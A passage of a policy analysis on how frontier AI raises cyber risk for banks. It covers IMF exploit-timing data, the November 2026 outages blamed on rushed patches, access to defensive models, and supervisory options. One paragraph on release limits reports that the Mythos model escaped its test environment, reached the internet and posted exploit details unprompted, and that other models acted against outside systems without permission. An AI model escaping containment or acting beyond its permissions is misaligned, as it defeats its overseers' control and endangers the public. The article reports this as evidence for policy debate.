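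Adrian and colleagues had charted a similar trend in June with data from the website Zerodayclock.com, which measures the time between the public disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that uses it. The data therefore cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. If the IMF's October figures rest on the same kind of data, the 70% exploited immediately is a share of those flaws, not of all flaws. The figure for 2026 may also be too high, because some flaws disclosed this year will first be exploited next year or later. And the time between disclosure and attack had been shrinking for years before Anthropic announced Mythos, so frontier AI cannot explain the whole change.

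Even with those cautions, the trend matters for the choice of tools, because a bank gains nothing from installing patches faster if attackers strike before a patch exists. It has to notice the intruders, keep them out of its other systems and restore its services. The IMF's figures therefore support the G7's interest in warnings and joint responses more than the worked example does. They also support having banks build barriers inside their own networks, which the G7 has not arranged, to limit what Adrian and colleagues call the "blast radius" of a breach.

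Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that a major attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses and make people doubt the system. A failure at one critical point could then grow into a wider shock. However, the IMF said in its report that cyber threats would not necessarily endanger financial stability unless weaknesses in the markets amplified them, according to the Xinhua reporters 耿 and 刘 (2026) in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*.

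This is reasoning about how a crisis might spread, and neither article estimates the cost of an attack. Vamvakidis and Wu do report that under the IMF's adverse stress scenario, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18% a year earlier. They present this as a general weakness and do not link it to a cyberattack. More capital would help a bank absorb losses during a payment system outage, but engineers would still have to restore the system.

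The IMF also calculated the same week that world growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower if the AI boom collapsed, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. This is an estimate of what could happen if investors lost confidence in AI companies, not of the cost of a cyberattack. The IMF mentioned a devastating AI-assisted attack only as one event that might shake that confidence, and said the scenario was not a forecast.

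### The outages of November 2026

In November, bank customers experienced disruption without any known attack on a bank. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported technical problems at JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. An updated version of the article added that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system that month.

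AI may still have contributed indirectly to the disruptions. Companies were rushing to patch flaws that AI tools had found, and rushed patches can cause failures. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that experts thought this probably caused the disruptions, including people's trouble accessing their bank accounts. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) also reported that some of these patches were making systems fail.

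The evidence is weaker for individual companies. Grantham-Philips and colleagues wrote that the problems appeared to come from "routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions", so the cause of JPMorgan Chase's outage is unclear. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. JPMorgan Chase had had access to Mythos since April, longer than almost any other bank. Mythos is one of the best tools for finding flaws, but access to it did not guarantee that the bank's services would keep running.

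In an August letter, Bailey urged financial firms and authorities to prepare for more vulnerabilities, faster patching and possibly new operational risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. When Martin reported on the letter on 1 September, companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but nobody had yet seen attackers exploit the newly disclosed flaws on a large scale. That could mean fast patching was working or that banks had time to test more carefully, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

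The G7's tools could be more useful here than the ministers' texts suggest. If a patch crashes one bank's payment system, a quick warning could stop other banks from installing it. Officials could also rehearse an outage of unknown cause, because a failed patch and an attack can look much the same for the first few hours. A bank should usually remove a failed patch, but removing a working one during an attack would let the attackers back in.

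### Better tools for defenders

Satsuki Katayama and European leaders wanted their banks and companies to have the best American models, which is why diplomats discussed the trusted partners scheme at Evian. Anthropic, which sells such a model, said in October that unequal access to defensive tools was one of the ways AI was increasing the risk to banks, according to bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026). The Financial Stability Board is examining how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence, Martin reported.

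But as the worked example shows, finding 140 flaws a month does little for a bank that can repair only 60. Adrian and colleagues add that AI defences need good data, careful management and systems that work together, which some banks lack. Access would help banks most, particularly small ones, if it came with tools and engineers for repair.

### Limits on release

Governments could instead try to keep the most dangerous models away from attackers. According to the FSB (2026), Bailey had asked the G20 to make safe release a priority and warned that many countries still lacked safeguards. Anthropic itself limited access to Mythos, and in October it asked governments for enforceable AI rules. The US government went further in June by barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

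Adrian and colleagues reply that governments cannot rely only on restricting a few tools. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, so other companies' models may gain similar abilities just by getting better at writing code. OpenAI announced competing cybersecurity models shortly after Mythos. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported concerns that hostile states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could also catch up rapidly.

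A model can also cause harm before it is released, so rules on release would have to cover testing too. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos escaped from its closed test environment and reached the internet. Without being told to, it then posted details of how to exploit a flaw to public websites. Martin noted that Bailey's warning followed several evaluations at OpenAI, Meta and elsewhere in which models had acted against outside systems without permission.

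Limits on release are still worth having because they give banks time to repair flaws. If attackers get an equally capable model six months later, the hypothetical bank with the larger repair team will have 60 unrepaired flaws by then, while the one that changed nothing will have 240.

### Binding rules for banks and their suppliers

Supervisors could also require banks to do more. Adrian and colleagues argue for public intervention because a bank's own economic incentive to spend on security may be too small. If a bank saves money by patching slowly and an attack then spreads from its systems, other banks and their customers pay for much of the damage. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend better incident reporting and resilience testing, and Georgieva also wants supervisors to test banks' resilience. None of them says a new international rule is necessary, and supervisors can already demand much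 under existing law, as the European Central Bank did when it asked large banks for action plans.

The best objection to a rule is that a bad one could make things worse. If every bank had to install every patch within three days, many would test less and cause more outages. A detailed rule might also be out of date within months, by the Five Eyes agencies' own reasoning, and banks would still have to wait for their suppliers to write the patches.

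Supervisors could avoid much of this by regulating results. They could require a bank to show that it can restore payments within a fixed time, even if its main supplier is offline, and let the bank decide which flaws to repair first. They could test the claim on real backups, which officials in a tabletop exercise cannot do. Where the law gives them power over technology suppliers, they could also ask how quickly those companies deliver patches. This would cost banks money, and small banks might need to share the work. But it would push banks to improve the repair and recovery that the G7's tools leave to them, and any G7 member could start without waiting for the others.
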